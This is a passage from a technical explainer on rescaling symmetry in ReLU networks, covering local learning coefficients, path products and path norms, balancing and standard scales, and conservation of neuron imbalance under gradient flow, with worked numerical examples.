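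In the one-neuron example, a tolerance of 0.005 allows ac to range from 0.9 to 1.1. A tolerance a hundred times smaller allows 0.99 to 1.01, so the strip becomes ten times thinner and k is ½. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but it shrinks at the same rate, so k is ½ there too.

The coefficient can also detect flatness that the Hessian misses. Lau and colleagues use a loss with two weights, (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, whose minima are the line w₁ = 1 and the point (0, 0). On the line, k is ½. At the point, k is ¼, because the loss near it rises only with the eighth power of the distance. An ordinary bowl with d weights has k = d/2, which would be 1 here.

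Rescaling multiplies every volume in weight space by the product of the dᵢ, which changes the constant in front of εᵏ but not the exponent k. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of parameters also preserves k, because locally it multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive bounds, and such a factor cannot change the exponent. The volume V(ε) itself can change at any fixed tolerance ε.

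The drawback is that k does not depend on how steep an ordinary minimum is. The losses ½w² and 500,000w² both have k = ½, although the curvature of the second is a million times higher. The coefficient therefore measures something other than sharpness, and it cannot support an explanation of a network's behaviour based on the steepness of its minimum.

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate k by sampling. Their sampler starts at the minimum and takes many small steps, each combining a downhill move, random noise and a pull back towards the minimum. The estimate is n/log n times the average rise in loss above its value at the minimum, where n is the number of training examples.

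This procedure does depend on distances. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is 100 for c and 0.01 for a, so steps small enough to be stable for c barely explore a. At (10,000, 0.0001) the two curvatures differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. Lau and colleagues therefore added preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size. They say the rescaled network would otherwise have needed prohibitively small steps.

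They then took a small ReLU network, multiplied one layer's weights by α and divided the adjacent layer's by α, varying α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimated coefficient stayed the same up to statistical error, with small error bars across repeated runs. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) appears to report the same test, so it is not an independent check.

The test is weaker than the range of α suggests. Lau and colleagues set the step sizes by hand from the α they had just applied, which largely undoes the rescaling before sampling starts. (Their formula divides the first layer by α, so the step factor there should be 1/α², but they print α². The code may define α the other way round.) They acknowledge that a practical method would have to learn the step sizes. They also used one α for a whole layer, so the experiment did not test separate factors for each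 neuron. The estimator also uses Euclidean distance to pull samples back towards the starting point, so it depends on a choice of metric that the definition avoids.

Better evidence that the estimator is accurate comes from deep linear networks, which have no activation function. Their exact coefficients are known, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns against extending such results to other networks. In deep linear networks, the coefficient is always half the local codimension, which is the dimension of weight space minus that of the set of minima. In general, this is only an upper bound, so other networks can be degenerate in ways that deep linear ones are not. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency* (Aoyagi, 2025) studies exact coefficients for three-layer ReLU networks but describes the theory as still in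 its early stages.

Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient at around 1,000 for a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, with 1,863,690 weights and biases. If the loss were shaped like an ordinary bowl, the coefficient would be half the number of weights and biases, or 931,845. Each of the network's 2,048 hidden neurons adds one rescaling direction in which the loss stays constant, and together these directions lower the figure by only 1,024. If the estimates are right, almost all of the network's degeneracy comes from something other than rescaling.

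## Describing a network by products of weights along paths

A path is one route through a network, from an input or a bias to an output. Its path product is the product of the weights along that route, including the bias if it starts at one. Rescaling never changes this product. Unlike the curvature measures, path products require only the weights, not a loss function or a choice of metric. They also relate directly to the network's output, which is a sum of inputs multiplied by path products.

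### Why rescaling cancels along a path

The running example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂), has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which makes four paths.

| Path | Path product | After rescaling A by 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A → output | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| x₂ → A → output | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| x₁ → B → output | 0 × 6 = 0 | 0 × 6 = 0 |
| x₂ → B → output | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 |

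A path enters each hidden neuron it passes through by one connection and leaves by another. Rescaling one of these neurons by λ multiplies the incoming weight by λ and divides the outgoing weight by λ, so the product of the weights along the path stays the same.

This also works when every neuron has its own factor. The weight from neuron u to neuron v is then multiplied by λᵥ/λᵤ. For a path through hidden neurons p, q and r, the factors are

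λₚ · (λ_q/λₚ) · (λᵣ/λ_q) · (1/λᵣ) = 1.

If a path starts at the bias of neuron v, rescaling multiplies the bias by λᵥ and divides the next weight by λᵥ, so the factors cancel again.

The vector of all path products is called the path-lifting. Stock and Gribonval called their version, which includes the biases, an embedding. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc used the name path-lifting. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues adopted that name in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (2023) because many different weight settings share the same vector, whereas an embedding would give each setting a different one. Neyshabur and colleagues had already used path products in Path-SGD, but they combined them into a single number and left out the biases.

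### The output as a sum over paths

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, start from a network with one hidden neuron, which has incoming weight v, bias w and outgoing weight u. Write 1[z > 0] for a switch that equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(z) = 1[z > 0]·z, so

u·ReLU(vx + w) = 1[vx + w > 0]·(uv·x + uw).

The path from the input has product uv, and the path from the bias has product uw. If u = 2, v = 3 and w = −6, these products are 6 and −12. At x = 3 the neuron is on, so the output is 6·3 − 12 = 6. Computing the output directly from the weights gives the same value, 2·ReLU(3·3 − 6) = 6.

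In a deeper network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of such expressions, adds its bias and multiplies everything by its own switch. Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term for each path:

f(x) = Σₚ Φₚ · aₚ(x) · xₚ.

Here Φₚ is the path product of path p, and aₚ(x) is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. xₚ is the value of the input where the path starts, or 1 if the path starts at a bias. The output is therefore an inner product of the path-lifting with a vector that depends only on the input and the activation pattern. A network with several outputs has one such sum for each output.

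At x = (1, 1), both neurons in the running example are on, and the sum over paths is 6 + 8 + 0 + 6 = 20. At x = (−1, 0.5), neuron A's input sum is −1, so it is off and its two paths contribute nothing. The output is 0·(−1) + 6·0.5 = 3.

The formula also gives the function's slope with respect to each input. This slope is the sum of the path products for the paths that start at that input and are on. Near (1, 1), the output rises by 6 + 0 = 6 per unit of x₁ and by 8 + 6 = 14 per unit of x₂.

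Path products alone do not always determine the activation pattern. For example, ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) are different functions, but each has a single path with product 1.

### Between the weights and the function

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes the path-lifting as a space between the weights and the function. The list of weights is finite, but rescaling changes it. Rescaling does not change the function, but the function belongs to an infinite-dimensional space, which makes it hard to work with directly. The path-lifting is finite and does not change under rescaling. While the activation pattern stays the same, the output is also linear in the path products, which is simpler than its polynomial dependence on the weights.

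Their main theorem bounds how much a network's outputs can differ between two weight settings, provided no weight is positive in one and negative in the other. The path distance between the settings is the sum of the absolute differences between their path products. At any input x, the outputs differ by at most this distance times the largest absolute input value or 1, whichever is larger.

Lowering B's outgoing weight from 6 to 5 changes one path product from 6 to 5, so the path distance is 1. At (1, 1) the output falls from 20 to 19, which is the largest change the theorem allows. The path distance between the original network and the version with A rescaled by 1/10 is 0, so the theorem guarantees equal outputs, even though the weights differ by as much as 18. Further rescaling can make that difference as large as you like, so a bound based on ordinary distances between weights can greatly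 overestimate the change in output.

The condition on signs is needed because ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) have a path distance of 0, but their outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 0. The condition holds for many small changes to a network, such as a short enough training step.

Like the relative Hessian, path products can differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways. The one-neuron version of ReLU(x) has one path product, equal to 1, while the eight-neuron version has eight, each equal to 1/8.

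The best argument for path products is that they remove the arbitrary scale and very little else. Lebeurrier and colleagues prove that if multiplying the weights and biases by positive factors leaves every path product unchanged, the change must be a rescaling. So two weight settings with no zeros, the same signs and the same path products differ only by a rescaling. When there are no zeros, the signs and path products therefore determine everything about the weights that rescaling leaves fixed.

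### Basis paths

Most path products in a large network can be calculated from the others. Suppose neuron A also feeds a second output, with weight 5. Its four path products are then 6 and 8 for the first output, and 15 and 20 for the second. Any three determine the fourth; for example, 20 = 15 × 8/6.

A set of basis paths is a smallest set of paths whose products determine the products along all other paths by multiplication and division. If no weight or bias is zero, the number of basis paths is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling makes one number per hidden neuron arbitrary. Neuron A has two incoming and two outgoing weights here, so it has 4 − 1 = 3 basis paths.

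Lebeurrier and colleagues give figures for a network that classifies small colour images and has three hidden layers of 500 neurons each. It has 2,042,510 weights and biases, 1,500 hidden neurons and about 3.84 trillion paths. By the formula above, the products along 2,041,010 basis paths are enough to determine the products along all the other paths.

Training cannot adjust path products one at a time, because paths share weights. Each weight from an input in this network lies on 500 × 500 × 10 = 2.5 million paths, and changing it changes all their products by the same percentage.

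In 2019, Zheng, Meng and colleagues proposed a norm that uses only basis paths, to avoid counting redundant ones. A network usually has more than one possible set of basis paths. In the example with two outputs, any three of A's four paths form such a set.

### Path norms and how to calculate them

A path norm turns the path-lifting into a single number. The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of the path products, which in the running example is 6 + 8 + 0 + 6 = 20. The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the path products, here √(36 + 64 + 0 + 36) = √136, or about 11.7.

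Two networks can have the same L1 path norm but different L2 path norms. The one-neuron and eight-neuron versions of ReLU(x) both have an L1 path norm of 1. The L2 path norm is 1 for the single neuron and about 0.35 for the eight, because squaring gives less weight to small path products.

In a network with one output, if no input value changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most δ times the L1 path norm. In the running example, where the norm is 20, moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the output from 20 to 22. This increase of 2 is exactly the limit, 0.1 × 20. The limit can be far too high in other networks because the norm ignores the signs of the weights. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, but its L1 path norm is 2.

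Adding up the path products one by one is impossible for a network of realistic size. Lebeurrier and colleagues count 2.24 × 10⁵³ paths in ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million weights and biases, for images of 32 by 32 pixels. A computer that handled a billion billion paths per second would need about 7 × 10²⁷ years to list them.

A forward pass, the ordinary calculation of a network's output, gives the same total almost at once. You replace every weight by its absolute value and set every input to 1. For the running example this gives

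2·(3 + 4) + 6·(0 + 1) = 20.

When no numbers are negative, each ReLU passes its sum through unchanged. The network then adds the absolute values of the products along all its paths. It doesn't need to list the paths, because each neuron sums its inputs before passing on the total.

The original network also returns 20 at (1, 1), but only because none of its weights is negative. If B's outgoing weight were −6, the output would be 14 − 6 = 8, while the L1 path norm would still be 20.

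For the L2 path norm, you square every weight instead and take the square root at the end. In the running example, the squared weights give 4·(9 + 16) + 36·(0 + 1) = 136, so the norm is √136. If you set every weight to 1, each path product is 1 and their sum is the number of paths, which is (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 4 in the example. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths of ResNet-18 this way. Gonon and colleagues (2024) timed a path-norm calculation for ResNet-18 at 15 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

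In the 2023 toolkit paper, Gonon and colleagues report an L1 path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a trained ResNet-18. For four deeper networks of the same family, the L1 norm exceeded the single-precision maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The L2 path norm of the same ResNet-18 was only about 250. The L1 norm can be this much larger than the L2 norm only if it sums a vast number of very small path products.

A single path is therefore rarely useful to cite in a deep network, but you can sum the squared products of weights along all the paths through one weight. Lebeurrier and colleagues show that one backward pass, the calculation that normally gives the gradients for training, can compute the derivative of the squared L2 path norm with respect to each squared weight. For each weight, this derivative is the sum of the squared products of the other weights on every path through it. Multiplying the derivative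 by the squared weight gives the sum of the squared path products through that weight, which rescaling cannot change.

For A's outgoing weight, the derivative is 9 + 16 = 25 in the original network and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 in the rescaled one. Multiplying by the squared weight gives 4 × 25 = 100 and 400 × 0.25 = 100. For B's outgoing weight, the result is 36 in both networks. The paths through A's outgoing weight therefore account for 100 of the total of 136 in both networks, even though rescaling changes the weight from 2 to 20. This gives a measure of a connection's size that rescaling doesn't change.

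It still does not show that the connection is important for the inputs the network receives, because the calculation counts every path in full, even one that is never active. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero for every input, but its only path has product −1 and both path norms are 1.

### Biases, skip connections and max pooling

Most earlier work on path norms covered networks made of simple layers, often without biases. The 2023 toolkit extends both the formula for the output and the calculation of the norms to any network of ReLU neurons whose connections contain no loops, along with several other common components.

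A bias works like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If neuron A had a bias of −2, the running example would have a fifth path, with product −2 × 2 = −4. The output at (1, 1) would drop to 16, and the L1 path norm would rise to 2·(3 + 4 + 2) + 6 = 24.

**Skip connections** carry a neuron's output past one or more layers, which creates shorter paths. A direct connection from x₁ to the output with weight 5 would add one path with product 5. The forward pass already includes such connections, so the calculation needs no change.

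An average-pooling neuron returns the mean of its K inputs, so each incoming connection has a weight of 1/K. The path products include these weights, so calculating the L2 path norm involves squaring them along with the others.

**Max pooling.** A max-pooling neuron returns only its largest input. A path through the neuron is on in the output formula only if it enters through that input. If several inputs tie, the toolkit counts the first in a fixed order. Selecting one input keeps the formula exact, but it breaks the shortcut for the path norm because the norm has to count every path.

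Suppose a max-pooling neuron receives inputs from two neurons that each copy the network's input x. There are two paths, each with product 1, so the L1 path norm is 2. But a forward pass with an input of 1 returns max(1, 1) = 1. Gonon and colleagues fix this by replacing the maximum with a sum before the forward pass, which gives the correct value of 2. The replacement is used only to calculate the norm, and the network itself keeps its max pooling.

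The toolkit also covers batch normalization after training, because the layer then multiplies and adds fixed numbers, as ordinary weights and biases do. It covers ResNets and many other image networks, but not the attention mechanism used in language models.

### Which simpler quantities survive in deep networks

With one hidden layer, you can often do without paths. Each path product through a neuron is one incoming weight times one outgoing weight, so the Euclidean norm of all the neuron's path products equals its incoming norm times its outgoing norm. For neuron A, this is √(6² + 8²) = 10, the same as 5 × 2.

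Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use this to build a path norm for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For each neuron, they multiply the absolute outgoing weight by the incoming norm and by a factor computed from the training data, then add up the results. The factor is smaller for neurons that are on, or off, for only a few training inputs. Without it, the sum for the running example is 10 + 6 = 16. The factor depends on the direction of the neuron's incoming weights and on its bias divided by their norm, and rescaling changes neither.

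They use an earlier result that a limit on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue also limits this norm. This holds even though rescaling changes the eigenvalue but not the norm. In the one-neuron network c·ReLU(ax), for example, the eigenvalue is a² + c², and rescaling cannot take it below 2ac, which is twice the path product. A small eigenvalue therefore implies a small path product.

In deeper networks, some rescalings change the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms. One example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The first layer has neurons P = ReLU(x₁) and Q = ReLU(x₂), and the second has R = ReLU(P + Q) and S = ReLU(P − Q). The output is R + S.

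| | Original | P rescaled by 1/3 | R rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's incoming norm × outgoing norm | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| R's incoming norm × outgoing norm | 1.41 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between the incoming weights of R and S | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Non-zero path products | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Sum of absolute path products through R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling P leaves P's product at 1.41 but changes R's, because P's outgoing weights include one of R's incoming weights. Rescaling R changes P's product for the same reason. To rank neurons in a deep network by this product, you would first have to fix the scale of their neighbours.

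The cosine has a similar problem. It measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same one. People may use it to judge whether two neurons respond to the same thing. The incoming weights of R and S are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Rescaling P by 1/3 multiplies its outgoing weights by 3, which changes the incoming weights of R and S to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their cosine to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Other factors for P can give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. None of these rescalings changes the values that R and S compute.

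Rescaling preserves the cosines between neurons' incoming weights in the first hidden layer, but generally not in later layers. Stock and Gribonval's matrix form of rescaling shows why. In a layer's weight matrix, each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column holds the weights from one neuron in the previous layer. Rescaling multiplies each row by its neuron's factor, which preserves the row's direction. It also divides each column by the factor of the neuron in the previous layer, which can change the direction of every row. In the first hidden layer, the columns are not divided because rescaling leaves the inputs unchanged.

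We can solve this problem by replacing the incoming weights of R and S with the products of weights along the partial paths from the inputs to each neuron. These products are (1, 1) for R and (1, −1) for S, both before and after rescaling P, because P's factor cancels. Rescaling R multiplies all its products by the same number, so the cosine stays at 0. Similarly, the sum of the absolute values of the path products through a neuron can replace the product of its incoming and outgoing norms.

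Some comparisons within a single layer are also invariant under rescaling. One is the product of the P-to-R and Q-to-S weights divided by the product of the P-to-S and Q-to-R weights. This ratio is −1 in all three versions, because each scaling factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and so cancels. It measures only how R and S differ in their relative use of P and Q, not how much any of the four connections matters.

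Researchers also measure the size of each layer by the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any neuron in it, and multiply these sizes across layers. Like the L1 path norm, the product limits how strongly the output can respond to the input. In the running example, the largest sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for the hidden layer and 2 + 6 = 8 for the output, so the product is 56. Rescaling A by 1/10 reduces the product to 1 × 26 = 26 without changing the function.

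For a network with one output, Gonon and colleagues show that this product is never smaller than the L1 path norm. It can be much larger. Suppose one hidden neuron has incoming weight M and outgoing weight 0, and another has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight M. Every path product is then 0 and the network always returns 0, but the product across layers is M² because it multiplies the largest values from each layer even when they never lie on the same path.

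A suitable rescaling makes the product of the layer sizes equal to the L1 path norm. Rescaling A by 1/7 makes its absolute incoming weights add up to 1, as B's already do. The layer sizes are then 1 and 14 + 6 = 20, and their product is 20, the same as the path norm. The same method extends to deeper networks by taking the neurons in order from the inputs to the outputs, dividing each one's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values, and multiplying its outgoing weights by that sum.

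## Putting every neuron on a standard scale before reading its weights

A standard scale, also called canonicalization or gauge fixing, is a rule that picks one network from each rescaling class. For example, the rule can rescale each neuron so that the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to 1. Every network in the same class then becomes the same network.

The best argument for a standard scale is that it works for every quantity at once, so you don't have to design a special measure for each question. Standardizing turns all members of a class into the same network, so anything you measure on that network is an invariant, including single weights, neuron outputs and the ordinary Hessian. The result is still an ordinary network with the same number of weights and the same output, so existing tools work on it and you avoid handling trillions of path products.

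### Three rules

The simplest rules set either the incoming norm or the outgoing norm of every hidden neuron to 1. The balanced rule makes each neuron's two norms equal.

| | Original | Incoming norm 1 | Balanced | Outgoing norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incoming weights | 3, 4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.90, 2.53 | 6, 8 |
| A's outgoing weight | 2 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| B's incoming weights | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2.45 | 0, 6 |
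| B's outgoing weight | 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 66 | 138 | 32 | 138 |

The incoming and outgoing norms multiply to 10 for neuron A and 6 for neuron B. Setting either norm to 1 makes the other equal to the whole product. Balancing makes each neuron's two norms equal, at √10 for A and √6 for B. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) gives incoming and outgoing weights the same fixed norm and stores the remaining scale in a separate number for each neuron. If the fixed norm were 1, those numbers would be 10 for A and 6 for B.

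In a deep network, one pass from the inputs to the outputs sets every incoming norm to 1. Rescaling a neuron also changes the incoming weights of the next layer, but the pass normalizes that layer afterwards. To set every outgoing norm to 1 instead, the pass runs from the outputs to the inputs. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) uses the incoming version and points out that it removes only the rescaling symmetry. Two networks on the standard scale can still compute the same function with different weights, as the one-neuron and eight-neuron versions of ReLU(x) do.

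### Why balancing minimizes the sum of squares

Baldi, Alexos and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance*, give a short derivation. Suppose the squares of a neuron's incoming weights add up to S and those of its outgoing weights to T. Rescaling by λ changes the neuron's total to

λ²S + T/λ².

The two terms, λ²S and T/λ², always multiply to ST. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the total is smallest when λ⁴ = T/S. The neuron is then balanced, and the total is 2√(ST), twice the product of its incoming and outgoing norms.

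For A, S is 25 and T is 4, so λ is about 0.63 and the total falls from 29 to 20. B's total falls from 37 to 12, so the combined total falls from 66 to 32. Half of 32 is 16, which is the sum over neurons of incoming norm times outgoing norm (5 × 2 + 1 × 6). In a network with one hidden layer, the smallest possible sum of squares therefore measures the same thing as a path norm.

The balanced rule picks the network in the class with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives it a justification that the other two rules lack.

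### The balancing sweep

In a deep network, balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbours, so the calculation has to repeat. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, go through the hidden layers in order and do the following for each neuron:

1. Calculate its incoming norm and its outgoing norm.
2. Multiply its incoming weights and bias by √(outgoing norm / incoming norm).
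3. Divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

One sweep covers every hidden layer once. In the earlier network, which has neurons P and Q in the first hidden layer and R and S in the second, Q has the same values as P in every sweep, and S has the same values as R.

| | P: incoming, outgoing sum of squares | R: incoming, outgoing sum of squares | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 8 |
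| After balancing P and Q | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41, 1 | 7.66 |
| After balancing R and S | 1.41, 1.19 | 1.19, 1.19 | 7.59 |
| After a second sweep | 1.30, 1.24 | 1.24, 1.24 | 7.56 |
| Limit | 1.26, 1.26 | 1.26, 1.26 | 7.56 |

Balancing R and S unbalances P and Q again, but by less than before.

Stock and colleagues proved that the weights converge to the unique member of the rescaling class with the smallest sum of squares. The minimum is unique because, with each neuron's factor written as eˣ, the sum of squares is strictly convex in the x's, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimum. Rescaling turns the squared weight w² from neuron u to neuron v into w²·exp(2(xᵥ − xᵤ)), and a sum of such exponentials curves upwards in every direction in which some difference xᵥ − xᵤ changes. Shifting all the x's by the same amount would leave every difference unchanged, but this is impossible because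 inputs and outputs have x fixed at 0.

The theorem requires non-zero weights to connect every hidden neuron to at least one input and one output. If a neuron has incoming norm 5 and outgoing norm 0, shrinking its incoming weights always lowers the sum of squares, so no rescaling minimizes it. You can delete such a neuron before rescaling, because it contributes nothing to the output.

Baldi and colleagues proved that balancing neurons in random order always leads to the same weights. Saul (2023), in *Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning*, updates all the rescaling factors in parallel and shows that the norm never rises and reaches its global minimum. When the norm is the sum of squares, that minimum is unique, so his method and the sweep end at the same network.

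Stock and colleagues' theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) proves exponential convergence for a continuous version of balancing in networks without activation functions. In practice, Pal and Rai needed fewer than 50 sweeps to balance a small image network, even after randomly rescaling its neurons.

An explanation of a trained network should use a copy balanced after training has finished. Stock and colleagues ran a balancing sweep after every training step, which changed the steps that followed and so produced a different network. In one test on a large image collection, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.60% to 70.10%. Carmo Terin added a penalty on imbalance to the loss. A weak penalty hardly changed the error on new inputs (0.516 against 0.517), while a strong one raised it to 0.63.

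A balanced copy also does not reliably show how the original would continue to train. Suppose a neuron's outgoing norm is ten times its balanced value and its incoming norm is a tenth of its balanced value. By Wang's formula, the direction of the incoming weights then changes 100 times as fast as in the balanced copy.

### Error bars and model comparisons

Pal and Rai tested whether a standard scale makes a practical difference when the Laplace approximation is used to put error bars on a network's predictions. This method places a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights around the trained ones, and the spread of predictions across this distribution gives the error bars.

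The width of the distribution depends on the curvature of the loss and on a setting called the prior precision, τ. Before using the data, the method assumes that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/τ, so a high τ means assuming that the weights are small.

The method picks the τ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. People also use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. For a network with n weights and biases θ and curvature matrix C, its logarithm is approximately

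log p(data | θ) − ½ log det(C + τI) + (n/2) log τ − (τ/2)‖θ‖².

Rescaling changes ‖θ‖² in the last term. It also changes C the same way it changes the Hessian, but τI stays fixed, so the determinant changes and nothing else in the formula cancels that change. In the one-neuron example, with noise variance 1, the selected τ is about 0.41 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1).

Their solution is to put the network on a standard scale before applying the method. This is equivalent to keeping the original weights and giving each one its own prior precision. If a weight is d times its standard-scale size, its precision is τ/d². Rescaling changes these precisions by the same rule as C, and the metric of an invariant curvature measure must also follow that rule.

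For the main test, Pal and Rai trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They then made 20 rescaled versions, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by a random factor, usually between about 0.4 and 2.7. The versions' outputs agreed to within 0.00001, but the selected prior precision differed by a factor of up to 4.14, and the class probabilities from the error-bar method differed by up to 26 percentage points. When they first put every version on a standard scale, these differences fell to about one in a million.

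Pal and Rai also trained 20 networks from scratch for comparison. The logarithm of the selected precision varied about 22 times as much across the rescaled versions as across the retrained networks (standard deviations of 0.356 and 0.016). So an arbitrary choice of scale can change the selected precision more than retraining does. But the small variation across the retrained networks shows that training left this network at nearly the same scale each time, and the larger variation came from rescalings they applied themselves.

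Rescaling could also reverse a choice between models. Pal and Rai compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with hidden layers of 64 neurons in one and 128 in the other. On a standard scale, the log marginal likelihood favoured the narrower network by 12,400. They then made 20 rescaled versions of each network at each of three strengths and compared all 400 pairs for each combination of strengths they report.

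| Rescaling of narrower network | Rescaling of wider network | Pairs that favour the wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0% |
| Medium | Medium | 0% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.2% |
| Medium | Weak | 19.8% |
| Strong | Weak | 100% |

Equal rescaling almost never reversed the ranking, because it lowered the wider network's score by more. Unequal rescaling did reverse it, even though neither network's predictions had changed. With every neuron on a standard scale, the narrower network ranked higher every time.

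The best evidence that this matters without artificial rescaling comes from three convolutional networks, also trained on CIFAR-10. The networks averaged 77.4% accuracy, but the usual method gave them an average confidence of only 52.6%. Standardizing first raised the confidence to 64.3% and barely changed the accuracy. For three ResNets, however, Pal and Rai found that training had already left the relevant weights near a standard scale, and standardizing did not improve the predictions. Their theorem guarantees that the error bars are consistent, but they may still be inaccurate.

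### Choosing between standard scales

The main objection to a standard scale is that the rule for setting it is a convention. Once you fix a rule, rescaling can no longer change which neuron in the running example has the largest incoming weight, but choosing another rule can.

Pal and Rai's family of rules makes it easy to see where the answer changes. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between a neuron's incoming norm s and outgoing norm t:

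s^(1 − γ) = t^γ.

This gives an incoming norm of 1 at γ = 0, balanced neurons at γ = 0.5 and an outgoing norm of 1 at γ = 1. In a network with one hidden layer, the incoming norm becomes (st)^γ. The largest incoming weight is then 0.8 × 10^γ for A and 6^γ for B, so B's is larger when γ is below about 0.44 and A's is larger above that.

| Rule | A's largest incoming weight | B's largest incoming weight |
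|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm 1 (γ = 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Balanced (γ = 0.5) | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Outgoing norm 1 (γ = 1) | 8 | 6 |
| Balanced sums of absolute weights | 2.14 | 2.45 |

Pal and Rai also used the marginal likelihood to choose γ. It was highest at 0.25 for the Fashion-MNIST network and at 0.5 for all three convolutional networks. These two values lead to opposite answers in the running example, so the data do not determine a single rule. The marginal likelihood also measures how well a bell-shaped prior fits the weights, not which connection matters. Pal and Rai assume that every γ gives a unique standard scale, and they have not proved that their sweep converges for values other than 0, 0.5 and 1.

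The last row of the table shows that "balanced" is ambiguous. Stock and colleagues' theorem also covers the sum of absolute weights, and minimizing that sum puts B ahead again. Definitions also differ on biases, which Stock and colleagues leave out of the incoming norm and Pal and Rai include. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) balances the outgoing weights against the size of the neuron's outputs instead of its incoming weights, so the standard scale depends on the data. With (1, 1) as the only input, this rule also gives 2.14 for A and 2.45 for B.

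Comparisons between layers depend on the rule even more. In the network with P, Q, R and S, the sums of squared weights in the three layers are 2, 2 and 4 when each hidden neuron has incoming norm 1, and 4, 2 and 2 when each has outgoing norm 1. Balancing makes all three 2.52. It gives every layer of a simple network without biases the same total, because each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights then have equal sums of squares. So the total size of a layer's weights can't show how important that layer is in a balanced network.

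Lebeurrier and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the smallest sum of squares is a natural choice rather than just a convention. In toy networks, the same rescaling minimizes the sum of squares, the size of the gradient, and the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. In larger networks these goals require different rescalings, so you have to choose a goal. They consider norm-minimizing rules heuristic and propose a rule that makes gradient descent on the weights behave as much as possible like gradient descent on the path products. With this rule, a network reached its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 in two-thirds of the usual number of passes through the data.

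Stock and colleagues also found that the best rule for training depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, making each outgoing norm 1.2 times the incoming norm gave 89.31% accuracy, compared with 86.98% for equal norms. When the network used batch normalization, equal norms did better, at 91.85% compared with 90.89%.

Some comparisons, such as A's weight on x₂ against its weight on x₁, are invariant under rescaling, so they come out the same under all these rules and don't need a standard scale. Others, such as A's weight on x₂ against B's, depend on the rule, so anyone who uses one in an explanation has to name the rule and justify it. One possible justification for the balanced rule is that training may bring networks close to balance anyway.

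## The case that training already settles the scale

If training already put every neuron on a standard scale, nobody would need to impose one. Rescaling can make a trained network's weights very uneven, but someone has to apply it after training. Training itself starts from weights of a known size and follows fixed rules, so it may reach only a small part of each rescaling class, in which case the size of a trained weight could be meaningful.

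### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A neuron's imbalance is the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights, which is zero if the neuron is balanced. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that gradient flow never changes the imbalance of any hidden neuron, whatever the training data.

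The law follows from the rescaling symmetry. Take a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v, and write g_w, g_b and g_v for the gradients of the loss with respect to them. Because rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, L(λw, λb, v/λ) does not depend on λ. Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

w·g_w + b·g_b − v·g_v = 0.

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −g_w, so ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·g_w. The same goes for b and v, and therefore

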